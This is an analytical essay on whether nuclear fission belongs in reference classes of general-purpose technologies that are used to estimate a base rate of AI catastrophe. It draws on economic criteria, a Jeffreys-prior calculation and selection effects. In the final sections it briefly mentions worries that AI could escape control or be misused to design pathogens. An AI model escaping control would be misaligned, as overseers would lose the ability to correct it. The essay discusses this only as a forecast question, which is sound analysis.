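# Whether nuclear fission belongs in base rates of technological catastrophe

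## The base-rate argument and the missing technology

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new case. For example, an insurer who knows only that a new customer is nineteen starts with the crash rate of past nineteen-year-old drivers and adjusts it after learning more. Those past drivers are the reference class, the set of cases the insurer uses to calculate the base rate.

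Some people apply the same method to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). There is no record of what happens when machines overtake people at most intellectual work, so these forecasters count how many earlier technologies of comparable reach, such as electricity and the computer, led to disaster. The count is zero on the usual lists, but most of them omit nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei in a chain reaction. Fission made possible the weapons that could kill a large part of humanity, so anyone who relies on the count has to decide whether the omission matters.

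### Why start from past cases

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes for the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He defends the method with research on forecasting. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that predicting from similar cases (the "outside view") is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than predicting from the details of the case at hand, when people apply both with equal skill. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner later reported that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff adds that most people judge probabilities near zero badly, and that past cases can at least suggest the right order of magnitude.

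Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this use of base rates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction from AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such an extinction is far too unlike anything in the past for these to help. A related complaint is that the method ends in "reference-class tennis", where each side picks the cases that suit it. Freitas-Groff partly agrees, but he answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which cases a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. That seems right, but it also means that a base rate is only as good as the reasons for choosing its cases.

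### The argument

In its standard form the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Advanced AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. History offers about two dozen earlier general-purpose technologies.
3. None of them caused a near-global catastrophe.
4. So the starting estimate that AI will cause one should be low.

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of an economy, that keeps improving, and that makes many further inventions possible. The economists Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey define it in nearly those words in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. A near-global catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, now more than 800 million people, within a few years. The Second World War, which killed something like 3% of the world's population, falls well short of that threshold.

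Careful writers, including the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, cite the record in premise 3. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he counted the events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. He found 11, a rate of about 2% a year, and put the rate for events that kill 10% at about 0.2% a year. All 11 were epidemics, wars or famines. Steinhardt inferred that the mere presence of a new technology cannot raise the risk far above the historical rate, because "many technologies have been developed throughout history and none has caused a catastrophe". His threshold for a catastrophe is 1% of the population, so his claim is stronger than premise 3.

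He does not conclude that AI is safe. He asks which technologies resemble the things that did kill people on that scale, such as plagues, which copy themselves, and armies, which coordinate. He thinks AI resembles several of them. He also names nuclear weapons as a danger, because they make the worst possible war worse. His essay therefore includes fission among the many technologies that have not yet caused a catastrophe, which is easy to miss if one reads only the sentence about the record.

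A looser version came up in a committee of the House of Commons of Canada on 26 November 2025. A member, Mr. Hardy, recalled scientists who had said that a person travelling in a car at 100 km an hour would die, and people who had expected the internet to put an end to work. He then turned to all the technology of the last hundred years and asked, in French, "what is so different now?" He wanted to know why Parliament had to legislate quickly, and he left the conclusion about safety unstated. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, conceded that many who had warned about earlier general-purpose technologies were wrong, but said that some were right: "It turned out that nuclear weapons were real." Fission dates from 1938, well inside Hardy's hundred years, though it doesn't come to mind as readily as the car and the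 internet.

Bourgon also answered that a system able to automate the work of automation is different in kind from earlier tools. This is an objection to premise 1, and it doesn't depend on what one decides about fission. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describe the same split among people who write about "transformative AI": some mean change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others mean something more drastic. If the more drastic reading is correct, ships and railways are too modest a reference class for AI.

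### The list of 24

The "two dozen" in premise 2 comes from *Economic Transformations* (2005), by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. Their list of technologies runs from the first farming to the present century.

| Period | General-purpose technologies |
|---|---|
| Before 1000 BC | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to 16th century | Water wheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
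| Late 18th and 19th centuries | Steam engine, factory system, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
| 20th century | Motor vehicle, airplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology |

Fission is not on Lipsey and his co-authors' list, either as a source of power or as a weapon. They wanted to explain economic growth, and fission may or may not meet their criteria. Other writers use much the same examples. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff*, Ben Garfinkel listed electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel among the most transformative technologies ever developed. He was asking whether working on such a technology gives a person much leverage over the future, so he was also not arguing about safety.

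Strictly speaking, none of the 24 technologies caused a near-global catastrophe, though a few deserve closer examination. The three-masted ship carried Europeans and their diseases to the Americas. Those diseases killed a large share of the people living there, but over more than a century, which is too slow to meet the definition. Iron was used to make weapons for many wars, and the internal combustion engine powered the tanks and bombers of the Second World War. Steinhardt attributes such deaths to war rather than to the technology used. That convention is defensible, but it would be awkward to keep for a nuclear war.

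The newest entries, biotechnology and nanotechnology, raise a different worry because the tally counts them as clean, though they are only clean so far. Bekar and colleagues describe both as still emerging. Steinhardt lists engineered pathogens and certain kinds of nanotechnology among the new dangers because they could produce self-replicators that nobody has encountered before.

### What fission is

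The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. In a few heavy materials, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, a nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split into two lighter nuclei. The split releases two or three neutrons and tens of millions of times as much energy per atom as burning coal does. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the process continues as a self-sustaining chain reaction.

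A reactor differs from a bomb in how many of the neutrons released by each fission cause another. Reactor operators use materials that absorb neutrons so that each fission causes, on average, one more. The energy comes out steadily as heat, which most power stations use to make steam and drive a turbine. In a bomb, conventional explosives force the material together so that the average rises well above one. The number of fissions then multiplies roughly every hundred-millionth of a second, and the reaction is over in about a millionth of a second. A single fission bomb destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938.

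A count that includes fission has to include hydrogen bombs, because they would not exist without it. Hydrogen bombs get much of their energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which needs temperatures of tens of millions of degrees. Weapon designers reach those temperatures by setting off a fission bomb beside the fusion fuel. Every hydrogen bomb in today's arsenals uses such a trigger, and in many designs further fission supplies a large part of the explosion as well.

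### From a clean record to a number

Suppose someone accepts the 24 as they stand. Dividing catastrophes by cases gives 0/24, which is zero, and zero is a bad estimate, since two dozen good outcomes do not prove that a bad one is impossible. Statisticians get round this by starting from a prior, an explicit assumption about the unknown frequency, and then letting the cases revise it. A standard choice is the Jeffreys prior, which takes its name from the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys. After *s* catastrophes in *n* cases it gives the estimate

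(*s* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

For 0 catastrophes in 24 technologies, that is 0.5 / 25, or 2.0%.

(The prior is a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5. The cases turn it into a Beta distribution with parameters *s* + 0.5 and *n* − *s* + 0.5, and the formula is the mean of that.)

The formula adds one imaginary case to the record and counts it as half a catastrophe. Before any real cases are included, the estimate is 0.5/1, or 50%. The 24 real cases, none of them catastrophes, lower it to 0.5/25, or 2.0%, which is above zero only because of the assumed half-catastrophe. Laplace's older rule adds two imaginary cases and counts one as a full catastrophe, so the same record gives 1/26, or 3.8%. The choice between the two estimates depends on which assumption is used, not on any fact about ships or computers.

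Freitas-Groff's analysis has the same problem. He applies the Jeffreys prior to inventions that might have looked threatening when they were new. His estimates of the chance that such an invention causes human extinction, a narrower outcome than a near-global catastrophe, range from 0.61% to 6.33%. He warns that these figures "depend heavily on the prior", because nobody has observed a human extinction.

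If every general-purpose technology carried a 3% chance of catastrophe, independently of the others, a run of 24 without a catastrophe would still occur nearly half the time. At 10% each, it would occur about 8% of the time. The chance per technology would have to exceed about 17% before such a run became less than 1% likely. The clean record therefore rules out the idea that these technologies usually end in disaster, but it does little to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk, and people who cite the record tend to be arguing about risks in that range.

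The estimate also depends on the length of the list. Bekar and colleagues mention scholars who recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution. A record of 0 catastrophes in 3 technologies gives 0.5 / 4, or 12.5%, about six times the figure for the longer list. A stricter definition of a general-purpose technology therefore produces a higher estimate, simply because it leaves fewer catastrophe-free cases to offset the imaginary one.

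The 2.0% figure is a chance per technology, with no time limit, so it isn't directly comparable to Steinhardt's 0.2%, which is a chance per year from all causes together. "Low" in the conclusion refers only to probability, and a 2% chance of 800 million deaths is still an expected loss of 16 million lives.

Putting fission back in the reference class raises three separate questions. The first is whether it belongs there, which depends on what the class is for. A list that economists drew up to study growth may be the wrong one for judging safety. The second is how to score fission's record. No nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity, so someone who counts only outcomes will enter another zero, which hardly changes the estimate, whereas a single full catastrophe would triple the numerator. The third is how to count the near-launches, the incidents in which a false alarm, an accident or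 a crisis brought a state or a commander close to using nuclear weapons. If some of those could easily have ended in a launch, a plain zero omits much of the Cold War evidence about the danger, and the scorer needs some way to enter a catastrophe that nearly happened.

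## Whether fission meets the economists' criteria

Economists drew up the list of 24, so it is fair to start by testing fission against their criteria. By their standards, leaving fission out was an oversight only if it meets those criteria. Whether such a list should be used to judge danger is a separate question.

### From three requirements to six

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the idea into growth theory in *General Purpose Technologies: Engines of Growth?* (1995). They argued that at any one time a few technologies account for a large share of productivity growth. Economists usually state their definition as three requirements, which Vernon Ruttan sets out in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity* (2008): wide use across industries, steady improvement, and further inventions in the industries that use the technology. These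 further inventions can make growth self-reinforcing. For example, a better chip makes it worth designing a better phone, and sales of the phone help pay for the next chip.

Bekar and colleagues instead use six characteristics, in a review they presented in 2016 and published in 2018. They play down productivity because they want to ask whether general-purpose technologies raise it, and a definition that required a rise would assume the answer.

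| Characteristic | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting technologies | It develops together with the technologies that produce and support it | Engineers use computers to design the chips for new computers |
| Technologies it enables | It makes possible many later inventions that are not part of it | Electricity helped to enable the computer, which enabled the internet |
| Social transformation | Some of those inventions change the economy, and often politics and society | Social media |
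| No close substitutes | Most of its applications would stop without it, and nothing else could take its place | Electricity in a computer |
| Wide range of uses | It has many uses, or one general use across much of the economy | Electricity (many), railways (one) |
| Crude beginnings | It starts out simple and narrow and grows more complex | The computer, which did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990 |

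To apply the test, you write the technology's history under the six headings and judge, without a points system, whether enough belongs under each. Bekar and colleagues do this for electricity and for the three-masted sailing ship, whose eligibility some of their readers had doubted. The ship had only a handful of uses, but they decided it qualified because sea trade came to matter to so many sectors.

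Mokyr (2006) questions the boundary in his review of the 2005 book. He says that a general-purpose technology is one that complements a lot of other techniques, and that readers have to decide for themselves how many is a lot. He also wonders why the list includes ships but not the screw, which goes into almost every machine. Whether fission qualifies is therefore also partly a matter of judgement.

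### Fission under the six headings

The definition covers "a single technology, or closely related group of technologies", so it can include reactors, their fuel and fission bombs together. The theory does not exclude weapons, although its subject is economic growth. Fighting is among the uses it lists for the three-masted ship. *Technological Transformation, IPRs and Second Best Theory* (Lipsey 2007) uses bronze to illustrate how much a general-purpose technology can change. Armies with bronze spears and interlocking shields could surround a smaller force and destroy it with few losses, which made empires of several cities possible.

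Fission clearly has the first characteristic, a set of supporting technologies that develop along with it. Most power reactors need uranium with an increased share of uranium-235, and the United States built its first large enrichment plants to make bombs. In *Military Procurement and Technology Development* (2005), Ruttan traces the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, to the Navy's 1950 decision to develop a reactor for its first nuclear submarine. Like the Navy's reactor, the one at Shippingport used ordinary water under pressure to carry away heat, and that design became one of the two industry standards.

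Fission enables fewer technologies than electricity does, though some are striking. A nuclear submarine can stay under water for months because its reactor needs no air. Hydrogen bombs need a fission trigger. Research reactors make molybdenum-99, which decays into the radioactive tracer that hospitals use in tens of millions of scans a year. Other reactor products sterilise medical supplies and power the Voyager space probes.

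Computing is a more doubtful example of a technology that fission enabled. According to Ruttan, the first program run on ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb, and the first 701 that IBM shipped went to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1953. But this shows only that bomb designers were early customers. Electricity enabled the computer in a much stronger sense, since computers cannot run without it. Few of the inventions that do depend on fission have led to the whole families of further inventions that the economists call a cascade.

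Fission's case for social transformation is strong in politics but weak in the economy. Since 1945 the great powers have built alliances, treaties and war plans around nuclear weapons, and bronze was credited for similar changes. In the economy, though, reactors changed little beyond the power station. Utilities assumed, as Ruttan puts it, that a reactor was "just another way to boil water". Electric motors, by contrast, freed factory owners from the central drive shaft of the steam age. Machines could then stand in the order in which workers used them, which helped prepare the way for Henry Ford's assembly line. A factory that switched from coal-fired to nuclear electricity had no such reason to change its layout.

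Lipsey and his co-authors, as Mokyr summarizes them, call an invention "technology-radical" if it rests on entirely new principles, as X-rays did, and "use-radical" if it does something in a very different way from earlier techniques, even with familiar parts, as the printing press did. A power reactor is technology-radical but not use-radical, because it uses a process unknown before 1938 to produce electricity, which Thomas Edison was already selling in the 1880s.

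Fission falls short more clearly on the criterion about substitutes. Bekar and colleagues require that no other combination of technologies be able to produce the application, and that the application fail completely without the technology. They suggest imagining that electricity vanished and everyone had to use the next best thing. Semaphore and a fast postal service could partly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the internet. If fission vanished instead, power companies would burn more gas and coal and build more dams, wind farms and solar plants. That would be expensive, and the coal and gas would add to global warming, but the internet would keep running. Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023 and still has electricity. Fission is nearly irreplaceable in only a few uses, chiefly submarines and hydrogen bombs.

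How much fission's substitutes count against it depends on whether a lack of substitutes is a good criterion. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject it because almost every accepted general-purpose technology has substitutes of some kind. Even electricity competed with gas for household customers in the 1930s. Their objection is fair, so the existence of coal cannot by itself disqualify fission. But gas could compete with electricity only for some jobs, such as cooking and heating, whereas coal, gas and hydropower can all do a reactor's main job, which is generating electricity. Cave and colleagues also keep "a wide variety of uses" as a criterion, which fission has more difficulty meeting.

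Reactors supply about 9% of the world's electricity, roughly half their share in the mid-1990s, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The strongest case for fission is France, which gets around two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, and in that sense most of the French economy depends on them. But electricity is the technology that spread through French homes and factories, and it is already on the list. Bekar and colleagues mention steam and hydroelectric generation as technologies that developed alongside electricity and supported it, and power reactors seem to belong in the same category.

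Fission has not spread far in its other uses either. Six countries run nuclear submarines, but shipyards have built only four nuclear cargo ships, and apart from Russia's icebreakers, civilian shipping still runs on oil. Isotopes are very important in hospitals and have some uses in industry, but most of the economy does not use them.

Fission fits the last characteristic, crude beginnings, more easily. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago sports ground, produced about half a watt when it started up in December 1942. A large modern reactor delivers more than a billion watts of electricity. But the economists also require the range of uses to widen as the technology matures, and fission's range of uses stayed much as it was in the 1950s. Experimentation with reactor designs also stopped early. Ruttan counts seven prototype power plants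 of different designs in the United States in 1962. By the middle of the decade the industry had settled on two designs, both cooled with ordinary water, before engineers knew whether the alternatives could become viable.

Fission therefore has two of the characteristics fairly clearly (supporting technologies and crude beginnings) and two in part (enabled technologies and social transformation). It largely lacks the other two. The older definition leads to much the same conclusion, because it first requires a technology to affect many industries.

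### Lasers, fuel cells and the inferred reason

Lipsey and his co-authors do not appear to have explained why they left fission out, so we can only infer the reason from their criteria. Most likely, they left it out because other sources can replace nuclear power and it never spread through most of the economy. Their treatment of hydrogen fuel cells, which turn hydrogen into electricity without burning it, supports this reading. Bekar and colleagues say that fuel cells have many of the characteristics that could make them a general-purpose technology, but don't count them as one because nobody has yet made them efficient enough for wide adoption. Fission has come much further than fuel cells, but it also had the potential and did not spread through the economy.

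These criteria favour widely used technologies. Shops, hospitals and observatories all use lasers, and Bekar and colleagues count them as a general-purpose technology even though they fitted into the existing economy and so caused little upheaval. Fission is almost the opposite, since it caused great political upheaval but operates in few places.

The laser also shows that a technology's absence from the list proves little. Those who examined the laser say it has the characteristics, yet it is not among the 24. It is also missing from the version that Lipsey presented in 2007, which he describes as the main technologies with transforming effects. That version has 25 entries because he adds the heavy plough of medieval Europe. He admits that the plough lacks multiple uses, but includes it because it transformed agriculture, which then made up perhaps 95% of the economy. He reports in a footnote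 that he and his colleagues have since merged the computer and the internet into a single technology. They revise the list too freely for it to settle whether fission qualifies, so that has to be judged by the criteria.

Lipsey holds nanotechnology to a lower standard. He concedes that it "has yet to make its presence felt", but lists it because he considers its potential so obvious. An economist using that standard in 1955 would very likely have listed fission, when enthusiasts were promising electricity "too cheap to meter". The difference in treatment can be defended, since nanotechnology is young and fission has had eighty years to spread. But the newest entries are still predictions, and such predictions can fail, as they did for fission.

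According to Bekar and colleagues, a historian can prove that something is a general-purpose technology (GPT) by finding all six characteristics, but failing to find them proves only that nobody has yet made the case. They allow an exception for technologies with few enough uses to check one by one. Felt-tip pens, for example, can be ruled out because every use of them has a close substitute. Fission also has few uses, and the largest has several substitutes, but the submarine and the hydrogen bomb make it harder to rule out. Lipsey and his co-authors wrote in 2005 that there will always be technologies that are "almost, but not quite GPTs", and fission looks like one of them.

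### Ruttan's list

Ruttan, by contrast, counted nuclear power as a general-purpose technology. In a lecture based on his book of the same title, *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), he named six such technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. He credited them with a "pervasive impact" on products and productivity across a broad range of American industries. The book also lists six, including nuclear power, but it adds mass production and combines semiconductors with computers. He also mentions nuclear power in his 2008 paper, in a footnote on the important industrial technologies of the twentieth century, and thanks Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar there for comments on a draft.

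Ruttan wanted to show that military research and purchasing had produced much of America's civilian technology, and nuclear power was his clearest example. He argued that without the fear of a German bomb, no American government would have paid for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Citing the writer Robert Pool, he added that without a weapons programme there would have been no enrichment plants, and without enriched uranium probably no nuclear navy or nuclear power industry. Chauncey Starr, a veteran of that industry, speculated that small reactors would still have appeared, mainly to make isotopes for medicine and industry.

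Ruttan may well be right that nuclear power had a military origin, but that is not evidence that it is a general-purpose technology. The computer had similar backers, and it qualifies because it later spread to almost every trade. Ruttan needs separate evidence that nuclear power spread comparably, and the history he gives mostly suggests that it did not.

According to Ruttan, the American nuclear industry seemed ready for rapid growth in the mid-1970s, when the oil crisis was expected to increase demand. Instead, worries about safety, health and the environment stopped its expansion by the end of the decade, which he says was "completely unexpected". Meanwhile, construction costs for plants of comparable size roughly quadrupled, after inflation, in little more than ten years. In 2005, Ruttan noted that utilities had ordered no new plants in the United States since 1978. Orders resumed a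 few years later, but only two of the reactors that followed have come into service, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024. They cost more than twice their original budget.

People still argue about who was to blame. The American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, blames the government (AIER 2026). It argues that subsidies encouraged utilities in the 1960s to order too many designs and ever larger plants, and that activist regulators then added delays and further costs. If that is correct, better policy might have produced a much larger industry. That would not change whether fission meets the economists' criteria, which concern how far a technology actually spread.

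Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, questioned Ruttan's choice of nuclear power because he found it unclear in what sense nuclear power was a general-purpose technology. He pointed out that it supplied 20% of American electricity in 2004 but only 8% of the country's energy. He also thought Ruttan's book was under-researched. He asked why Ruttan had passed over other candidates, such as the standard shipping container, and complained that the book never estimates what share of American industrial production its technologies account for.

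Brauer's percentages are suggestive but not decisive, because none of the six characteristics sets a minimum market share. It matters more that electricity from the other 80% does exactly the same work. Ruttan could rightly reply that a fifth of the supply in the world's largest economy is a large contribution from one invention, but economists would expect an important technology of the ordinary kind to make a large contribution to one industry.

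Other economists' examples also give Ruttan little support. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives seven examples, including steam engines, semiconductors and the discipline of chemical engineering, but not nuclear power. These are only illustrations, so the omission is weak evidence.

Leaving fission out of a reference class of general-purpose technologies is defensible, and probably fits the economists' criteria better than including it. But economists don't all agree, since one who knew this literature well counted nuclear power in 2005, 2006 and 2008.

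## Whether leaving fission out is principled or cherry-picked

A person can apply the economists' criteria correctly and still use their list of 24 for the wrong job. To cherry-pick is to choose cases for the answer they give. Nobody can check an arguer's motives directly, but four questions about the list help:

1. Did someone draw it up before the argument about AI, and for another purpose?
2. Does its criterion, breadth of economic use, have anything to do with the capacity for catastrophe?
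3. Does that criterion itself remove dangerous technologies?
4. Would the arguer keep the list if it gave the opposite answer?

### Where the list came from

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar did not cherry-pick when they left fission off their 2005 list. They published it well before the present argument about AI, and their theory of growth did not depend on whether technology looked safe. Using their list gives protection similar to that in medical trials, where researchers usually have to state in advance which outcome they will measure so that they can't pick the most flattering one afterwards.

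Someone who borrows the list of 24 might still be cherry-picking, because there are other lists to choose from. Ruttan's 2006 list of six, which includes nuclear power, also served an argument about growth. A person who doubts that AI is dangerous can use the list of 24 and a person who is worried can use Ruttan's, and both can truthfully say that an economist drew up their list for other reasons.

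Nate Silver's book *On the Edge* (2024) instead ranks inventions on a "technological Richter scale", where each whole step up means ten times the impact and about a tenth as many cases. Electricity, the car and the internet get an 8. Nuclear weapons get a 9, along with fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press. Silver admits that nuclear weapons are an odd case, since people in a country with nuclear protection may hardly notice them in daily life, but he gives them a 9 because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. He also uses the scale to discuss how large the effects of AI might be, so, unlike the two economists' lists, it isn't independent of the debate about AI.

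Many people who make the argument don't use a list. Mr. Hardy, for example, named the car and the internet when he asked the Canadian committee about a hundred years of technology. These may have been the first examples he thought of, and choosing cases that way is worse than taking all 24 from a book.

### Breadth and danger

A reference class is useful when its members share whatever produces the outcome. Insurers group young drivers together because inexperience causes crashes. Grouping drivers by the first letter of their surname could also give a stable crash rate for each letter, but those rates wouldn't help insurers estimate a nineteen-year-old's risk.

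How widely a technology is used has some bearing on how dangerous it is. If a whole continent lost electricity for a year, water pumps, refrigerators and hospitals would stop working, and enormous numbers of people could die. Wide use also makes a technology harder to withdraw once its harms appear, as with oil-burning engines.

But a technology doesn't need many users to kill a tenth of humanity within a few years. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and together they hold about 12,000 warheads. The danger of such a weapon depends on how much a single use destroys, how many uses can happen at once, and whether the damage spreads by itself. The economists' criteria measure none of these. Lasers, for example, meet the criteria, but it is hard to imagine them threatening a tenth of humanity.

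How much this counts against the list depends on how one expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Some people worry that companies and governments will hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. That catastrophe would come from widespread use, so electricity and the computer are reasonable comparisons. Others worry that one system, or one person using it, will design a pathogen or shut down power grids, which would take very few users.

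People who doubt the more alarming forecasts accept much of this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor group AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that its economic effects will take decades because firms have to build products around a new technology and reorganise their work. Electricity, for instance, did little for productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology. The slow spread of electricity is therefore good evidence about jobs and productivity, but much weaker evidence about attacks.

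*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to the comparison more generally. It grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because two technologies can spread at the same speed and still differ completely in what they can eventually do.

Narayanan and Kapoor use earlier technologies to predict how fast AI will spread, a question for which history offers many cases. They don't use the historical record to calculate a chance of catastrophe, and they say that AI risk has no useful reference class. Their position is consistent, but someone who wants a low base rate can't cite them in support of it.

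### How danger can keep a technology off the list

People restrict technologies that frighten them. Fewer firms can then experiment with those technologies, and they find fewer new uses, so the technologies never become general. Most technologies on a later list of general ones will be safe, partly because restrictions kept the dangerous ones from becoming general.

Suppose that 30 technologies could have become general, and that six of them were capable of causing a near-global catastrophe. Governments recognise five of the six in time and restrict them, and the other 25 technologies spread. A historian who lists those 25 will find one dangerous technology among them, or 4%. Among the original 30 the share was 20%. In general, if *d* is the share of dangerous technologies at the start, and *r* is the chance that people restrict a dangerous one so firmly that it never spreads, the share on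 the list is

*d*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *dr*)

These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that the effect is large only if people recognise the danger before the technology has spread and the restrictions hold. If *r* is zero, the list gives the true share, and as *r* approaches one, the list looks perfectly safe whatever *d* is.

Fission fits this description. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the United States government owned all material that could sustain a chain reaction and treated most knowledge about it as secret from the moment of discovery. No American company could own a reactor until 1954, or the fuel for one until 1964. An inventor with an idea for a new use of fission had nowhere to test it. International controls followed. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the International Atomic Energy Agency (which inspects nuclear sites), the Non-Proliferation Treaty, decades of diplomacy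 and even military confrontation as part of what it took to stop the bomb from spreading.

For a few years fission had a second group of uses, outside the power station, which died out mainly because of the danger. From 1957 the United States ran Project Plowshare, which studied whether nuclear explosions could dig harbours and canals and release natural gas from rock. The explosions did release gas, but it was slightly radioactive and nobody would buy it. The test-ban treaty of 1963 made large excavations nearly impossible because it prohibited explosions that sent fallout across a border. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred explosions for similar purposes, but no lasting industry came of those either.

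Cost and fear both held back civilian nuclear ships. The American cargo ship *Savannah* cost much more to run than an oil-burning ship. Japan's nuclear ship, the *Mutsu*, leaked a little radiation on its first voyage in 1974, and local fishermen kept it out of its home port for weeks.

Electricity is the most important case because it is where fission came closest to being general. Narayanan and Kapoor say that reactor accidents harm the people nearby, and that the resulting backlash "is generally thought to have severely hobbled" nuclear power. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, writes that the backlash after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed the industry.

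The dates do not support this in the United States. The Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. American utilities had placed their last plant orders for decades in 1978, and they had been cancelling plants since the mid-1970s, when electricity demand began to grow more slowly and loans became expensive. The steep rise in construction costs that Ruttan describes had also begun before the first accident. The accidents no doubt made recovery harder, but the industry was already in serious trouble.

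Other countries provide better examples of fear limiting the use of nuclear power. In November 1978 Austrians voted, by a margin of about one percentage point, not to switch on the country's finished power reactor at Zwentendorf. Construction costs can't explain that decision, because the owners had already spent the money. The same is true of Germany's decision to close working reactors.

Cost and fear are also hard to separate, because safety rules make reactors more expensive. Even under ideal rules, an owner would have to spend a good deal on containing radioactive material, and it seems fair to count that expense as a consequence of the danger itself.

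France gives some idea of what might have happened with less fear. Its government kept building reactors through the 1970s and 1980s despite protests, but even there fission was still used mainly to generate electricity. If other countries had been less fearful, several more might have followed France, but fission would still have had close substitutes. Restriction therefore explains part of why nuclear power stayed small, but probably not why fission is missing from the list of 24.

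The process does not always work. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the American government once controlled exports of encryption software, wanted a way into private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and the government's own decisions later undid most of these controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Biotechnology, which is on the list of 24, has a similar history. In 1974 molecular biologists called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments because they feared creating new pathogens. The following year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, and regulators relaxed most of them within a few years.

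These cases show that early restrictions need not be permanent, but they are less reassuring about the list than they seem. If governments lift restrictions on technologies that turn out to be harmless and keep them on the dangerous ones, the list will skew even further toward safe technologies than if they had lifted none.

Restrictions also made many of the technologies on the list safer. Narayanan and Kapoor mention steamboats, mines and early aviation, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation penalized them for it. The clean record of the 24 therefore reflects both the technologies and the rules people made for them. It gives some support to the claim that AI will turn out well if people restrain it as they restrained earlier technologies, but much less to the claim that restraint is unnecessary.

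A further difficulty arises if AI can't be restricted as fission was. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly successful because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They say that AI has no such physical bottleneck, and that rivals can match the best systems within months. They would rather prepare society to withstand attacks, for example by repairing software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. But if they are right about the bottleneck, a dangerous form of AI would spread along with the harmless ones, and the relevant share in the example above would be 20%, not 4%. Bourgon disagrees about the bottleneck. He told the House of Commons of Canada committee that the race to build machines cleverer than people depends on highly specialised chips and enormous data centres, and that governments can control both. On his view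 AI could be restricted, but only if governments choose to restrict it.

This matters only to someone who gives weight to what could have happened, because the missing technologies would add only zeros to a count of actual outcomes.

### The case for exclusion

One can also defend the omission on safety grounds alone, by arguing that the record of nuclear weapons is a poor guide to the danger from AI. Engineers design bombs to destroy things, and states hold them and guard them closely, whereas AI is a commercial tool that hundreds of millions of people use for ordinary work. A bomb also goes off because a leader decides to use it, while most people who worry about AI expect it to malfunction or escape control.

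The point about purpose has some merit, since weapon designers spent decades making warheads more destructive and nobody develops a spreadsheet program with that aim. But fission also has peaceful uses, and several technologies on the list have military ones. Smiths made iron into swords as well as ploughs, and an airplane carried the bomb to Hiroshima. Anyone who excludes fission for its military uses should, to be consistent, either exclude iron and the airplane too or split each technology, keeping its peaceful uses on the list and moving its military uses to a separate class of weapons. But if technologies can be split this way, the record of general-purpose technologies will leave out any killing done with them, however many people die.

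AI has military uses too, and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that the danger from AI and the danger of nuclear war may become intertwined. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the right analogy for AI is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons, but they are discussing only accidents with otherwise harmless applications. They set military AI aside because it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis, so theirs is not a general argument for leaving fission out. The comparison is a good one within those limits, because states raced to build more bombs but had no similar race in nuclear power, where a country that neglected safety would mostly have hurt itself.

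The distinction between decisions and malfunctions gives only limited support for leaving fission out. If only malfunctions count, fission can stay on the list as one more technology that hasn't caused a near-global catastrophe. The worst reactor accident, at Chernobyl, killed about 30 people within a few months, and estimates of the eventual deaths from cancer run from thousands to tens of thousands, far below 800 million. If decisions count as well, nuclear bombs have to be included, but so does every deliberate misuse of AI.

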